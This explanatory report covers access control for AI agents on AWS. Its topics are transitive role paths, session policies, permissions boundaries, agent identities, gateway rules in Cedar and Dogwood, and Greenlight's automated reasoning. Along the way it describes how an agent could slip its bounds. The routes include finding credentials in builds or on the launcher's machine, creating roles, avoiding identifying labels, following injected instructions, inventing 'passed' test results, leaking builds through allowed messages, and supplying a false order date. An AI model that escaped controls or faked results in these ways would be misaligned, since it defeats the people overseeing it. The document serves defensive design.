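In July 2026, SpecterOps announced in *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* that its commercial product BloodHound Enterprise could analyze AWS. The product reads identity-based and resource-based policies, trust policies, permissions boundaries, SCPs and RCPs, and covers more than 150 kinds of relationship between over 20 types of resource. It doesn't yet cover RDS databases, container repositories or Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. SpecterOps says false alarms are close to zero but gives no measurements.

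If the graph includes an edge for every connection that might help an attacker, analysts may have to search through thousands of useless paths. SRA's *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* describes a tool that leaves out noisy relationships and lets an analyst add others during an investigation. The results are easier to use, but a missing path is weaker evidence that no route exists.

### Access that no cloud policy records

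Even a perfect search of AWS's policies would miss some routes, because other systems also control access to data.

A program on a server may be able to connect to a database over the network without sending any request that AWS's authorization engine evaluates. Its access then depends on firewalls, routing and the database's own login. AWS has a separate network reachability analyzer, Tiros, but its answers have to be combined with those about policies. The network can also block a path. Shevrin and Margalit assume that an attacker can log in to every server remotely, which avoids missing paths but causes some false alarms.

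Databases keep their own lists of users and permissions. If Ana has a database account that can read the salary table, an analysis of AWS policies won't show that access. Kubernetes, a system for running applications, also has its own permissions. On AWS, a Kubernetes cluster can have "access entries" that connect AWS roles to permissions inside the cluster. BloodHound Enterprise reads these entries, but an analysis of policies alone won't show what a role may do inside the cluster.

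AWS itself also records some access outside its policy documents, including in the encryption-key grants mentioned earlier and in the older access control lists of S3 buckets. BloodHound Enterprise reads both.

Services can also act on someone else's behalf. Suppose a bucket's policy lets an AWS logging service write to it. The policy names only the service, but any customer who can choose where the service sends its logs may be able to make it write to the bucket. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because the service has permission to write but can't determine whether the customer directing it should. The bucket's owner can prevent this with a condition on the account or resource the service is acting for. An analyzer that ignores service principals, as Access Analyzer does when it reports outside access, won't warn the owner that this condition is missing.

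Data can also leave the resource that the policies protect. If a program copies the payroll files to a reporting bucket every night, anyone who can read that bucket can read the salaries, even if they can't act as any principal with access to the original files. To find this route, an analyzer would need edges for data movement as well as permissions. Harrison and colleagues touch on this idea. One command in their model grants the right to read a file and immediately removes it, which leaves the matrix unchanged, but they still count it as a possible leak because a real program could have copied the contents in between.

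Some paths begin outside AWS. A company may let a build process on the code-hosting site GitHub take on an AWS role to deploy new versions of an application. The role's trust policy names the outside identity, but permissions in GitHub determine who can change the code that the process runs. A person with no AWS account may therefore be able to act as the role. The same applies when employees sign in through an identity provider such as Okta, whose administrators can control group membership. SpecterOps already had models of GitHub and Okta before it added AWS, and connecting such models is one way to find paths that cross between systems.

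Stored credentials are harder to handle because a policy that allows someone to read a file doesn't specify what the file contains. Anyone who finds a password or access key in that file can act as its owner. AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy covers 3,061 actions in its October 30, 2026 version, according to IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026). It allows its holder to read any object in any S3 bucket, and the settings of functions, where developers often keep credentials. It also allows reading values in Parameter Store, an AWS service for configuration data and secrets, though encrypted values require access to the key as well. Other policies can still block any of this access.

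Someone with read-only access can change almost everything if a setting they can read contains an administrator's access key. Datadog Security Labs hasn't decided whether to include such permissions in its catalog, because they may or may not lead to a credential. Adding an edge for every readable file would connect almost everything to everything else, but leaving these edges out would miss real paths. A company can scan its files and settings for credentials and add an edge wherever it finds one, so that the closure includes these edges. The graph will still omit any credential that the scan overlooks.

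## Can these tools bound what an AI agent can reach in a cloud account?

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and make tool calls or cloud requests on its own, based on a goal, whereas an ordinary program sends the requests its developers wrote into it. In *Trust and security top of mind*, Kelly (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, attributes agents' flexibility to the "intentions and goals" that people give them as instructions.

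An AI agent given the same goal can make different requests on different days, so nobody can list them in advance. Tests and logs cover only the requests it has already made.

An analysis of all possible requests doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. If no request by the agent's role can read the payroll files, the agent can't use that role to read them, even if it misunderstands its task or follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

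Agents can call more than 15,000 AWS operations through a server that AWS runs, according to *3.6 blog6*, chrislee1901's summary of an AWS post. Their roles can also be broad. The policy AWS wrote for its own cloud cost-management agent lists 239 actions across 41 services, according to IAMTrail's *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy*. One of those actions reads the settings of any function, including any credentials stored there. This one policy doesn't show how broad agents' roles usually are, but at nearly 11,000 characters it would be hard to judge by eye.

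### A worked bound

Suppose a company gives the testers' work from the previous section to an agent, which tests new versions of an application and publishes the results. The agent can run under two roles in account 111, Tester and a new role named Reporter.

| Role | Direct access | Roles it can take on |
|---|---|---|
| 111/Tester | Read objects in the Builds bucket; write and delete objects in the Results bucket | Deployer |
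| 111/Reporter | Read objects in Results; send messages to the Alerts queue | None |
| 111/Deployer | None | Curator |
| 222/Curator | Read objects in the Photo bucket | None |

The agent can directly access everything in the first two rows. The closure of Tester and Reporter also contains Deployer and Curator, so the agent can reach Photo too, although it doesn't need photos to test software.

The program that launches the agent can remove this access by assuming the Tester and Reporter roles itself, attaching a session policy P to each session, and giving the agent only those sessions' credentials. P allows reading objects in Builds whose names start with "app7/", reading and writing objects in Results, and sending messages to Alerts.

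| Step | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Direct access | Read Builds; read, write and delete in Results; send messages to Alerts |
| With transitive access | All of the above; read Photo |
| With session policy P | Read the app7 files in Builds; read and write in Results; send messages to Alerts |

P doesn't allow taking on a role, so neither session can become Deployer, and this removes the path to Photo. If P did allow that step, P wouldn't limit the new Deployer session, because a session policy caps only its own session.

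A resource's policy in the same account can still grant access directly to a session without an Allow from P. The company can close this gap by adding a statement to P that denies every action on every resource except the app7 files, the objects in Results and the Alerts queue. The policies on these resources could still permit additional actions, such as deleting results, so an analyzer has to read those policies too.

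With the Deny in place, the bound is:

> Using these two sessions, the agent can't read or change any AWS resource except the app7 files in Builds, the objects in Results and the Alerts queue.

Access Analyzer can't compute this by itself, because its internal findings don't cover queues, chains of roles or session policies. But no other policy can override the Deny, so the company can check the Deny separately. It puts the Deny in a policy document with a statement that allows everything, and uses a custom policy check to see whether the document grants access to Photo. If it doesn't, the Deny blocks every such request.

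The bound fails if the agent obtains other credentials. For example, one of the builds might contain an access key, and P doesn't limit the key's owner. If the launcher runs on the same machine, the agent could also find the launcher's credentials and start a session without P.

Other programs can also extend the agent's reach. Suppose a deployment program releases every build that has a file marked "passed" in Results. The agent has no permission to release software, but it can trigger a release by writing that file.

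### Shared roles

A separate session for each task gives a narrow bound on what an agent can reach. When several agents share a role, or many people share an agent, the role needs enough permissions for all of their tasks.

Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes this problem for agents on Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. If the agent's tools are Lambda functions, each function receives AgentCore's identity but not that of the person who made the original request, so all users share one role. The company using the agent must either give that role more access than most users need or prevent some of them from doing their jobs. AWS's log shows the role but not the person, and after someone leaves the company, the agent's other users may still be able to run tools that person left behind.

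If Ana needs the agent to read payroll files and Ben needs it to read invoices, the agent's shared role can read both. Ben may then be able to get salary data by asking the agent, and analyzing his own policies won't reveal this.

To find such routes, an analyzer needs to know who can call the agent. In an example from AWS, a software provider offers one agent to two other companies. Before a role at the first company can use the agent, AWS evaluates both the provider's resource-based policy and the identity-based policy in the company's account. The second company's requests must also come from its own private network. These policies determine who can give the agent instructions, but not what the agent can do afterwards.

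A graph search could include an edge to the agent's role from everyone who can instruct the agent. Some of the paths it found would be false alarms, because the agent might refuse a harmful request. But if the search left out an edge because the agent usually refuses, a finding that no path exists would depend on the model's behavior as well as on the policies.

### Authority borrowed from a user

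Other agents act with the authority of the person they work for. AWS recommends giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for", according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. For someone with few permissions, this is a useful limit. For an administrator it is hardly a limit at all, unless the agent also has a cap of its own:

> access on Ana's behalf = Ana's access AND the agent's cap

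If the agent runs on Ana's laptop and uses her credentials, AWS may not be able to tell its requests from hers. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates a way to label them. Coding agents usually set environment variables that identify them and the current session. A small program on the laptop reads these variables when it requests credentials, and the company's identity provider adds the information to the token it issues. AWS records the information in its log, and policies can refer to it. A company could therefore let Ana read a bucket but deny the same request when it comes from her agent.

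The program is difficult to fake because Apple's App Attest lets the identity provider verify that a request comes from an unmodified copy. The variables are easier to evade, because a malicious agent could start the program without them. Steele points this out and describes the method as best-effort and more useful for operations than for restricting access. An analyzer could prove that AWS denies every request with an agent's label, but the proof wouldn't cover requests from an agent that avoids the label.

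Some of an agent's authority also lies outside AWS. AWS's *IWorkloadIdentity* describes an AgentCore identity as tying together IAM roles, API keys and OAuth flows. OAuth is a standard way for a person to let a program act for them in another service, such as a calendar or a code repository. According to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS*, such a flow begins when the agent's program takes the user's ID from a signed token and sends it to AgentCore with the program's own name. AgentCore returns an access token for that user and program, which the program uses to obtain the OAuth token.

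An AWS role can request a signed token that identifies it to an outside service. In an AWS example, the token names the role and its account and is valid for 15 minutes. The outside service decides what the token's holder may do. An analysis of AWS policies may therefore show that an agent can obtain a token for the company's code repository, but it won't show whether the agent can then delete the code.

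### When the agent changes its own reach

Agents that set up cloud systems may need to create roles and functions. Suppose an analyzer correctly finds at nine o'clock that such an agent has no path to the Photo bucket. Five minutes later, the agent creates a role that can read the bucket and a function that runs under that role, so the finding is now out of date. Access Analyzer recomputes its internal findings only once a day, so the agent could copy the whole bucket before a new finding appears.

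A result can also go out of date even when neither the agent nor the company changes a policy. Many roles use AWS's ready-made policies, which AWS updates. IAMTrail has recorded 113 versions of one of these policies, ReadOnlyAccess, since 2019, or more than one a month on average.

One solution is to re-run the analysis for every policy change, preferably before it takes effect. The company can require the agent to submit policy changes to a release process, which applies them only if the analysis passes. This keeps the bound precise, but it works only if the agent has no other way to change policies. Re-running the analysis only for policy changes would also miss cases where the agent's reach grows without any change to the policies in its own account, such as when someone connects it to a new tool that has its own credentials for another account.

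### Caps that survive change

The other solution is to prove a limit on what the agent can reach, whatever it does. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, described the principle: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (quoted in Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

Permissions boundaries make this possible even for an agent that creates roles. The company writes a boundary named AgentCap, attaches it to the agent's role, and includes this statement in it:

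```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:PutRolePolicy"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111:role/agent/*",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
    "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111:policy/AgentCap"
  }}
}
```

The agent can now create roles and write policies for them, but only if their names start with "agent/" and they have AgentCap as their boundary. The company reserves that prefix for such roles. It then uses a solver to check four properties of AgentCap:

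| Property | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| It denies access to Photo and other protected resources, including changes to their policies | Reaching them directly |
| It allows creating and editing roles only if they have AgentCap as their boundary | Creating a more powerful role |
| It allows taking on roles, passing them to services and changing code that runs under them only for roles that start with "agent/" | Using a more powerful role that already exists |
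| It doesn't allow removing or editing AgentCap | Escaping the cap |

Each property concerns a single request, but together they bound what the agent can reach in any number of steps. The agent starts with a role under the cap, and each step from such a role leads only to another role under the cap, so by induction the agent never reaches a role that can read Photo. The company doesn't have to predict which roles the agent will create, so the proof avoids the search that Harrison and colleagues showed to be undecidable in general.

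The proof holds only if its list of steps is complete. The third property covers the best-known ways to use another role but may miss others. AWS may also need several different permissions to enforce this property, because a policy for changing a function's code refers to the function, not to the role the function uses. A cap that allows only a short list of actions is safer than one that tries to exclude every dangerous action.

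AgentCap also doesn't control who uses the agent's roles. The agent could create a role whose trust policy lets an outsider assume it. The outsider would then have the role's permissions, though never more than the cap allows.

Organization-level policies leave fewer details to get right. If the agent has its own account, an SCP on that account covers every role in it, including any the agent creates later. The agent normally can't edit the SCP from inside the account. An RCP on account 222 can also protect Photo by denying access to every role that isn't on a short list.

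RCPs can also restrict which outside programs may take on a company's roles. In February 2026, AWS (2026) began letting trust policies and RCPs refer to details that Google, GitHub, CircleCI and Oracle include in their identity tokens. A company whose coding agent runs on GitHub can use these details to stop processes it doesn't recognize from taking on the agent's role.

These caps also have gaps. The SCP on the agent's account stops applying once the agent assumes a role in another account, so it should also deny assuming such roles. SCPs and RCPs don't apply to an organization's management account, and RCPs cover only some AWS services. None of these caps limits an OAuth token for an outside service, a database password or an access key that belongs to someone the cap doesn't cover.

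A cap also has to allow every task the agent may receive, while a session policy can be limited to one task. A company can use both, with the cap as a permanent limit and the session policy as a tighter limit for each task.

### Policies that agents write

Agents can also write policies for other programs. DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026) describes an agent that narrows old roles people are afraid to change. The agent reads Access Analyzer's findings about unused permissions, checks when each action was last used, and drafts a narrower policy. Access Analyzer's check for new access then compares the draft with the old policy. If the draft allows nothing new, the agent submits it to the company's code repository for review.

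This is a good use of a language model because the check doesn't depend on how the model produced the draft. A mistake in the draft can't give the role more access than it had, but it can remove a permission the role needs. The check doesn't detect this second kind of mistake, so the reviewer should concentrate on it.

A policy for a new application has no old version to compare with, so somebody has to write a requirement. An agent may satisfy that requirement without achieving its purpose. Suppose the requirement forbids reading objects in the payroll bucket but doesn't mention the bucket's policy. If an agent's first draft fails, its second might allow `s3:PutBucketPolicy` on the bucket. This draft passes, although anyone with that permission may be able to rewrite the bucket's policy and give themselves access to the objects. The requirement should therefore also forbid the known ways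 of gaining access.

The company must also keep the check out of the agent's control. If the agent can edit the requirement or deploy a policy directly, a passing check proves little.

A language model may not be necessary to write policies for some applications. Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* mentions an AWS tool that generates them through deterministic analysis. The same input should always produce the same policy, which makes the tool's mistakes easier to reproduce and fix.

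### AWS's "IAM for agents"

On December 1, 2026, AWS announced a preview of "IAM for agents" at re:Invent, its annual conference. According to KBY Technologies, every agent and sub-agent will get its own verifiable identity and credentials.

*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on AWS's documentation, appears to describe the same feature, though it doesn't use the name "IAM for agents". AWS compares a program's running environment with a template and, if they match, issues an identity in the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The preview is free in all of AWS's commercial regions and supports AgentCore's runtime and gateway as well as Amazon EKS, AWS's service for running applications on Kubernetes.

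| Type of credential | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| JWT, a signed token | At most 1 hour |
| X.509, a certificate | 12 hours by default; administrators can choose from 1 to 12 |

Companies can manage these identities centrally for a whole organization, and the resource names include the organization's identifier, which helps auditors trace them.

Separate identities partly solve the problem with shared roles, because the company can tell its agents apart and give each one different permissions. The short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. But neither feature narrows an agent's permissions. As KBY Technologies points out, an agent that runs under a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called.

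How an analyzer should treat these identities depends on how they fit into policy evaluation. KBY Technologies, writing the day after the announcement, couldn't yet tell how they would relate to existing roles and policies. 林 describes how AWS issues credentials, but not how a policy would name an individual agent or whether Access Analyzer covers the new identities. If each agent still acts through a role, the methods in this section apply unchanged. If agents become a new kind of principal, AWS's models will need rules for them, including rules for whether boundaries and session policies apply.

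Google Cloud's *agent identity* describes a SPIFFE identity for each agent and gives the exact format for naming it in an allow policy. The name includes the project, location and agent, so an administrator can grant access to one agent without creating a service account for it. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* adds that the identity is tied to the agent's lifecycle and calls it more secure than a service account.

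### Harm within the agent's permissions

The testing agent's bound lets it write objects in Results. Suppose it uploads a file that marks a build as "passed". It may have run the tests correctly, or it may have skipped them and invented the result. The principal, action, resource and conditions are the same in both cases, so the formula has the same value and AWS must make the same decision. No analysis of permissions can distinguish the two cases, because the difference isn't in the request context.

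The agent could also overwrite last year's results by mistake. A narrower policy could prevent this by letting the agent write only to the current build's folder, but the agent could still replace a correct result there with a wrong one.

A similar problem is that AWS evaluates each request separately, so an agent that may send one message to Alerts can usually send a million. Limiting quantity requires another mechanism. Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which AWS announced along with IAM for agents, lets a company set a spending limit on AI models for each user, group or role, and blocks requests before they reach a model once the limit is reached. This limits the cost of a runaway agent but not the damage it can do with cheap requests.

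Harm can also come from a combination of allowed requests. The agent is allowed to read confidential builds and send messages to the Alerts queue. If a supplier reads that queue, the agent can leak a build by copying parts of it into messages. An analyzer can warn that the agent has both permissions, but it can't determine whether a particular message contains confidential code. The company could split the work so that the agent that reads the builds can't send messages. But whichever agent runs the tests must be able to report a result, so it can report a false one.

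## Can the same reasoning check the rules on an agent's tool calls?

A support agent for an online shop issues refunds by calling a tool, such as a Lambda function. Its AWS role either allows it to call that function or doesn't. A $50 refund and a $5,000 refund have the same principal (the role), action (the call) and resource (the function). The amount is in the message to the function, and AWS's authorization engine doesn't read that message, so no policy on the role can allow the small refund and deny the large one.

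The shop could put a limit in the agent's instructions, but the model might misread them or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a customer's message. An employee could approve every refund, but people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. The shop could also write the limit into the function's code. This is more reliable, but AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that such checks become hard to audit when a company has them in many tools.

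### A checkpoint outside the agent

When an agent pays out money, the language model produces text that names a tool and gives values for the tool's inputs, and an ordinary program then makes the call. With Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, generally available since March 2026, the agent's calls pass through a gateway, which compares each one with the company's policies and blocks any call that no policy permits. The policies are outside the agent, so they still apply if the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

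Companies can write these policies in Cedar, the language that AWS designed for easy analysis. The tools describe themselves to the gateway through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and AWS turns these descriptions into a Cedar schema. The gateway can then use details that the role's policies can't:

| Part of the request | What AWS's authorization engine sees | What the gateway sees |
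|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent's role | The signed-in user, with details such as "gold customer" |
| Action | Calling a function | ProcessRefund |
| Resource | The refund function | The gateway |
| Context | Source address, time and so on | The tool's inputs, such as the amount |

When the agent requests a list of available tools, the gateway also leaves out those that the policies would always deny. One of AWS's example policies allows bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. If no other policy allows such discounts, the list for an agent serving a gold customer shouldn't include the discount tool.

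### One refund rule

Another of AWS's examples limits refunds with two policies, which in simplified form are:

```text
permit ProcessRefund   when refundAmount < 500
forbid ProcessRefund   when orderDate + 90 days < now
```

The gateway applies both to every refund:

| Amount | Age of the order | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 days | Yes | No | Allow |
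| $5,000 | 10 days | No | No | Deny |
| $50 | 120 days | Yes | Yes | Deny |

The limit still holds when the model chooses the amount. If the tool pays exactly the amount in the call, no single refund can reach $500, whatever led the model to request it.

The date is less reliable because, in AWS's example, orderDate is also an input that the model supplies. If the model gives last week's date for an order from last year, the forbid rule doesn't match and the gateway allows the refund. The shop can prevent this by having the refund tool look up the date in the shop's records. The model can't change a customer's tier, because the gateway takes it from a signed token.

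### What the solver can flag before use

A mistake in a policy can be hard to see, so AWS runs Cedar's analyzer on the whole set when an administrator attaches it to a gateway. If the analyzer finds a likely mistake, the operation fails and the administrator gets a description of the problem. AWS's examples of such mistakes come down to formulas with no solution:

| Policy | Formula | What it means that no request satisfies it |
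|---|---|---|
| Permit refunds up to $1,000 if the customer is gold and platinum | tier = "Gold" AND tier = "Platinum" AND amount ≤ 1000 | The policy can never apply |
| Permit discounts if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is platinum | NOT (quantity ≥ 100 OR quantity < 100 OR tier = "Platinum") | The policy allows every discount |
| Permit refunds under $100 for gold customers, but forbid refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers | tier = "Gold" AND amount < 100 AND NOT ((tier = "Gold" OR tier = "Platinum") AND amount < 500) | The forbid cancels the permit |

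In the gold-and-platinum policy, the author meant "or" but wrote "and". The analyzer can also find the opposite of the discount policy, a rule that denies every request. For example, a forbid rule that applies to refunds under $500 or at least $500 would block every refund.

AWS argues that pattern matching can't find such errors. That seems too strong for examples this short, since a simple program could compare the limits in them. The case for a solver is stronger when many rules interact.

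The analyzer can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, the old version refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. The new version refuses them only if the order is also for more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. The analyzer reports that the new version is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

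None of these checks can show whether a limit is the one the company wanted. If someone types 5000 instead of 500 in the refund rule, the rule still allows some requests, blocks others and conflicts with nothing. Comparing the rule with an earlier version would reveal the change, but this isn't possible when the rule is new.

### Greenlight

AWS released a preview of a broader service, Greenlight, on December 1, 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations by default. The company using Greenlight decides which connections to allow. A language model drafts policies from documents and data the company selects, such as its procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources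 outside the agent's approved access.

People review the drafts, and Greenlight deploys the approved policies to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source environment that isolates an agent. The company can later supply records of the agent's recent activity, which Greenlight uses to propose changes to the rules. Reviewers need to be careful with these proposals, because a mistake the agent has been making for weeks may look like normal work in the records.

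AWS presents this as an alternative to testing. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* that an agent with 99.9% accuracy at each step has only about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step task without a mistake. Greenlight doesn't make the agent more accurate. It blocks mistakes that break a rule, but refunding $50 for the wrong order may not break any.

Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, told Lichtenberg that the technology could "mathematically prove that an agent would behave a particular way". More exactly, it can prove which calls the policies will allow. The agent may still try forbidden calls or fail to make a call it should.

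As with cloud policies, a company has to run the analysis again whenever it changes a rule or adds a tool, although Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that companies will have to test each rule only once.

Frank Dickson, principal analyst at Dickson Research, says that enforcing rules outside the agent isn't new. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, he points to AgentCore Policy and Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April, as examples. He thinks the advance is that Greenlight checks the rules themselves before they reach the agent, including what they allow over a series of calls.

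### Rules about sequences of calls

The $500 rule limits each refund but not the total, so the gateway would allow eleven refunds of $499, which add up to $5,489.

A company can prevent this with Dogwood, an open-source policy language that AgentCore also supports. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that Dogwood rules can depend on what has already happened in the same session. For example, a rule can require an approval before a transfer, or block an action after a certain number of uses. It can also keep a running total under a budget, which for refunds would amount to:

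> allow a refund only if (refunds so far in this session + this refund) ≤ $500

The total starts at zero, and every refund the rule allows leaves it at or below $500. By induction, the session's refunds can never total more than $500, however many calls the agent makes. The rule doesn't limit what one customer receives over several sessions, so the shop would have to track each customer's total somewhere else, such as in the refund tool.

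Session rules also help with the testing agent from the previous section, which could read a confidential build and then send parts of it to a supplier. A rule could block all messages to the Alerts queue once the agent has read a build. To let the agent report its results, the company could give it a separate tool that can send only "passed" or "failed", so the agent can't use it to send copied code.

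Checking such rules in advance is harder than checking a single call. An agent with 20 tools can make ten calls in about ten trillion orders, even without counting the inputs. Dickson says Greenlight's solver considers every order in which the agent could call its tools and searches for one that breaks a rule.

A program doesn't have to go through the orders one by one to do this. A standard method is to keep track only of the facts that the rules depend on. Suppose the shop allows refunds only after an identity check. The only fact that matters is whether a check has succeeded in this session, so ten trillion sequences reduce to two states:

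| Has an identity check succeeded? | Effect of another identity check | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| No | If it succeeds, the answer becomes "yes" | Blocked |
| Yes | None | Allowed |

Every session starts in the first row, and only a successful check leads to the second. This proves that no sequence of calls leads to a refund without a check.

The shop probably wants something stronger, which is that the customer who receives the money is the one who passed the check. If it states this as the requirement, a solver can find a counterexample:

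```text
CheckIdentity(customer = "Dana")                   result: verified
ProcessRefund(customer = "Eli", refundAmount = 50)
```

The rule allows both calls because a check has succeeded, but Eli never passed one. The shop can fix the rule by requiring a successful check for the same customer. Tests might miss this problem if every conversation involved only one customer.

Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight also identifies kinds of access that are harmless separately but together could let an agent take an unintended action. Like the tools that search for transitive access, it can presumably find only the kinds of connection its model includes.

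### What a proof assumes about the tools

The gateway sees what a tool receives and what it returns, but not whether the tool did its job. CBINEWS relays Dickson's account of AWS's documentation, which describes several limits that follow from this. The examples from the shop are illustrations:

| Limit | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| The analysis assumes that tools report correctly what they did | The identity check returns "verified" for the wrong person |
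| It knows only the facts that the rules and calls contain | A rule lets managers approve larger refunds, but nothing in the call shows who is a manager |
| It treats different spellings as different values | A rule names "limited_edition", but the call contains "limited-edition" |

A tool's false report can also make a running total wrong. If the refund tool pays a customer but reports a failure, a total that counts only reported successes will be too low, and the session can exceed its budget. The induction is still correct, but it covers only the refunds that were reported as successful.

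The effect of a different spelling depends on how the company writes the rule. AWS's discount policy makes an exception for "limited_edition" products. A call that contains "limited-edition" doesn't match the exception, so it can get a discount the company meant to withhold. If the policy instead listed the products that qualify for a discount, the gateway would refuse any spelling that isn't on the list, which could annoy a customer but wouldn't cost the company money.

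According to Dickson, the documentation covers rounding. Suppose a rule limits a refund to half an item's price, and the item costs $9.99. Half is $4.995, so a tool that rounds up and refunds $5.00 exceeds the limit even though the rule is correct.

Dogwood rules can also use scores from other systems, such as one that estimates whether a message is an attack on the agent. A solver could show, for instance, that a rule blocks every call with a score above 0.8, but not that attacks get high scores.

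Some of Greenlight's checks end without an answer, and as with Zelkova's "unknown" results, the safest response is to treat them as failures. Dickson adds that the permission check covers only the runtime and gateway the customer names and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another gateway. Dickson advises treating every result of the form "verified, provided that..." as a list of things the company still has to check for itself.

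### From English to logic

Greenlight and AgentCore both let people describe rules in English, which a language model then translates into a formal policy. The computer scientist André Platzer has objected in IEEE Spectrum that no proof shows the translation is correct. A solver can't check the policy against the original English because it can only compare formulas. Dickson makes the related point that the mathematics can prove a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

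Bice explains Greenlight's proofs by comparing an airline's agent to a chess player. In chess, a player must never leave the king where it can be captured, and the agent must never leave a passenger stranded. But chess has an exact definition of when a king can be captured, while an airline would have to write its own definition of "stranded". It could choose any of these:

| Formal rule for canceling a ticket | What could go wrong |
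|---|---|
| The passenger must have another confirmed ticket | The other ticket may be for next month, or for a different city |
| The other ticket must be for the same route within 24 hours | The agent can't cancel for a passenger who no longer wants to travel |
| As above, unless the passenger asked to cancel | The agent may misunderstand a question as a request to cancel |

A solver could prove that the agent's policies enforce any one of these rules, but people at the airline have to decide which one they mean, and they may disagree. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech whom CBINEWS also quotes, expects security, legal, communications and finance teams all to want a say. Bellamkonda says a finance team can set a maximum refund, but an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

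The number of rules makes the problem harder. LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. A model that translated 99% of 2,000 rules correctly would still get 20 wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

AWS has several ways to catch translation mistakes. AgentCore first checks a draft against the tool descriptions, which catches a rule that refers to "amount" when the tool's input is called "refundAmount". Cedar's analyzer then looks for rules that allow or deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the language model uses the results to correct its draft. AWS says this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures. The loop works best on mistakes that make a rule absurd, so it may miss an extra zero in a number.

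Another AWS product, Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, has a similar translation problem because it compares a model's statements with formal rules. Reviewers can now see which part of the original document a rule refers to, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). This would help a reviewer notice, for example, that a rule has $5,000 where the document has $500.

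AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a way to make ambiguous translations less common by automatically improving the definitions of a policy's terms. This makes reviewers' work easier, but they are still needed because a clear definition can be wrong.

Greenlight partly addresses this problem with a preview that shows reviewers which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before they accept it. This lets people judge a rule by its effects without reading any logic. The preview is particularly good at revealing rules that are too strict. For example, reviewers will probably notice if a new refund rule would have blocked 300 of last month's ordinary refunds.

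A preview of past calls is much worse at revealing rules that are too loose. Suppose the shop's largest refund so far was $450. Limits of $500 and $5,000 would both have blocked none of the recorded refunds, so their previews would look the same. A reviewer could catch a mistaken $5,000 limit by adding a scenario with a $1,000 refund and seeing that the rule doesn't block it, but only if they think of that scenario. Proofs were supposed to remove this weakness of testing. A solver could help by producing an example close to the limit, such as a $4,999 refund, so the reviewer can decide whether the agent should be able to make it.

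Companies can also try out a rule on live traffic before it blocks anything. Dickson recommends starting new rules in a mode that only records what they would have stopped, and making one named person responsible for each rule. Microsoft offers something similar for the network connections of agents it hosts. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, explains how a company can attach an outbound policy to an agent, observe its connections in Audit mode, then switch to Enforced mode and verify which destinations the policy allows and denies.

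Live traffic, like old logs, reveals a loose rule only once the agent has made a call that the rule should have blocked. The shop can afford to find out this way when the call is a $50 refund, but for actions that nobody can undo, Dickson advises keeping a person involved until the company has reason to trust the rules.
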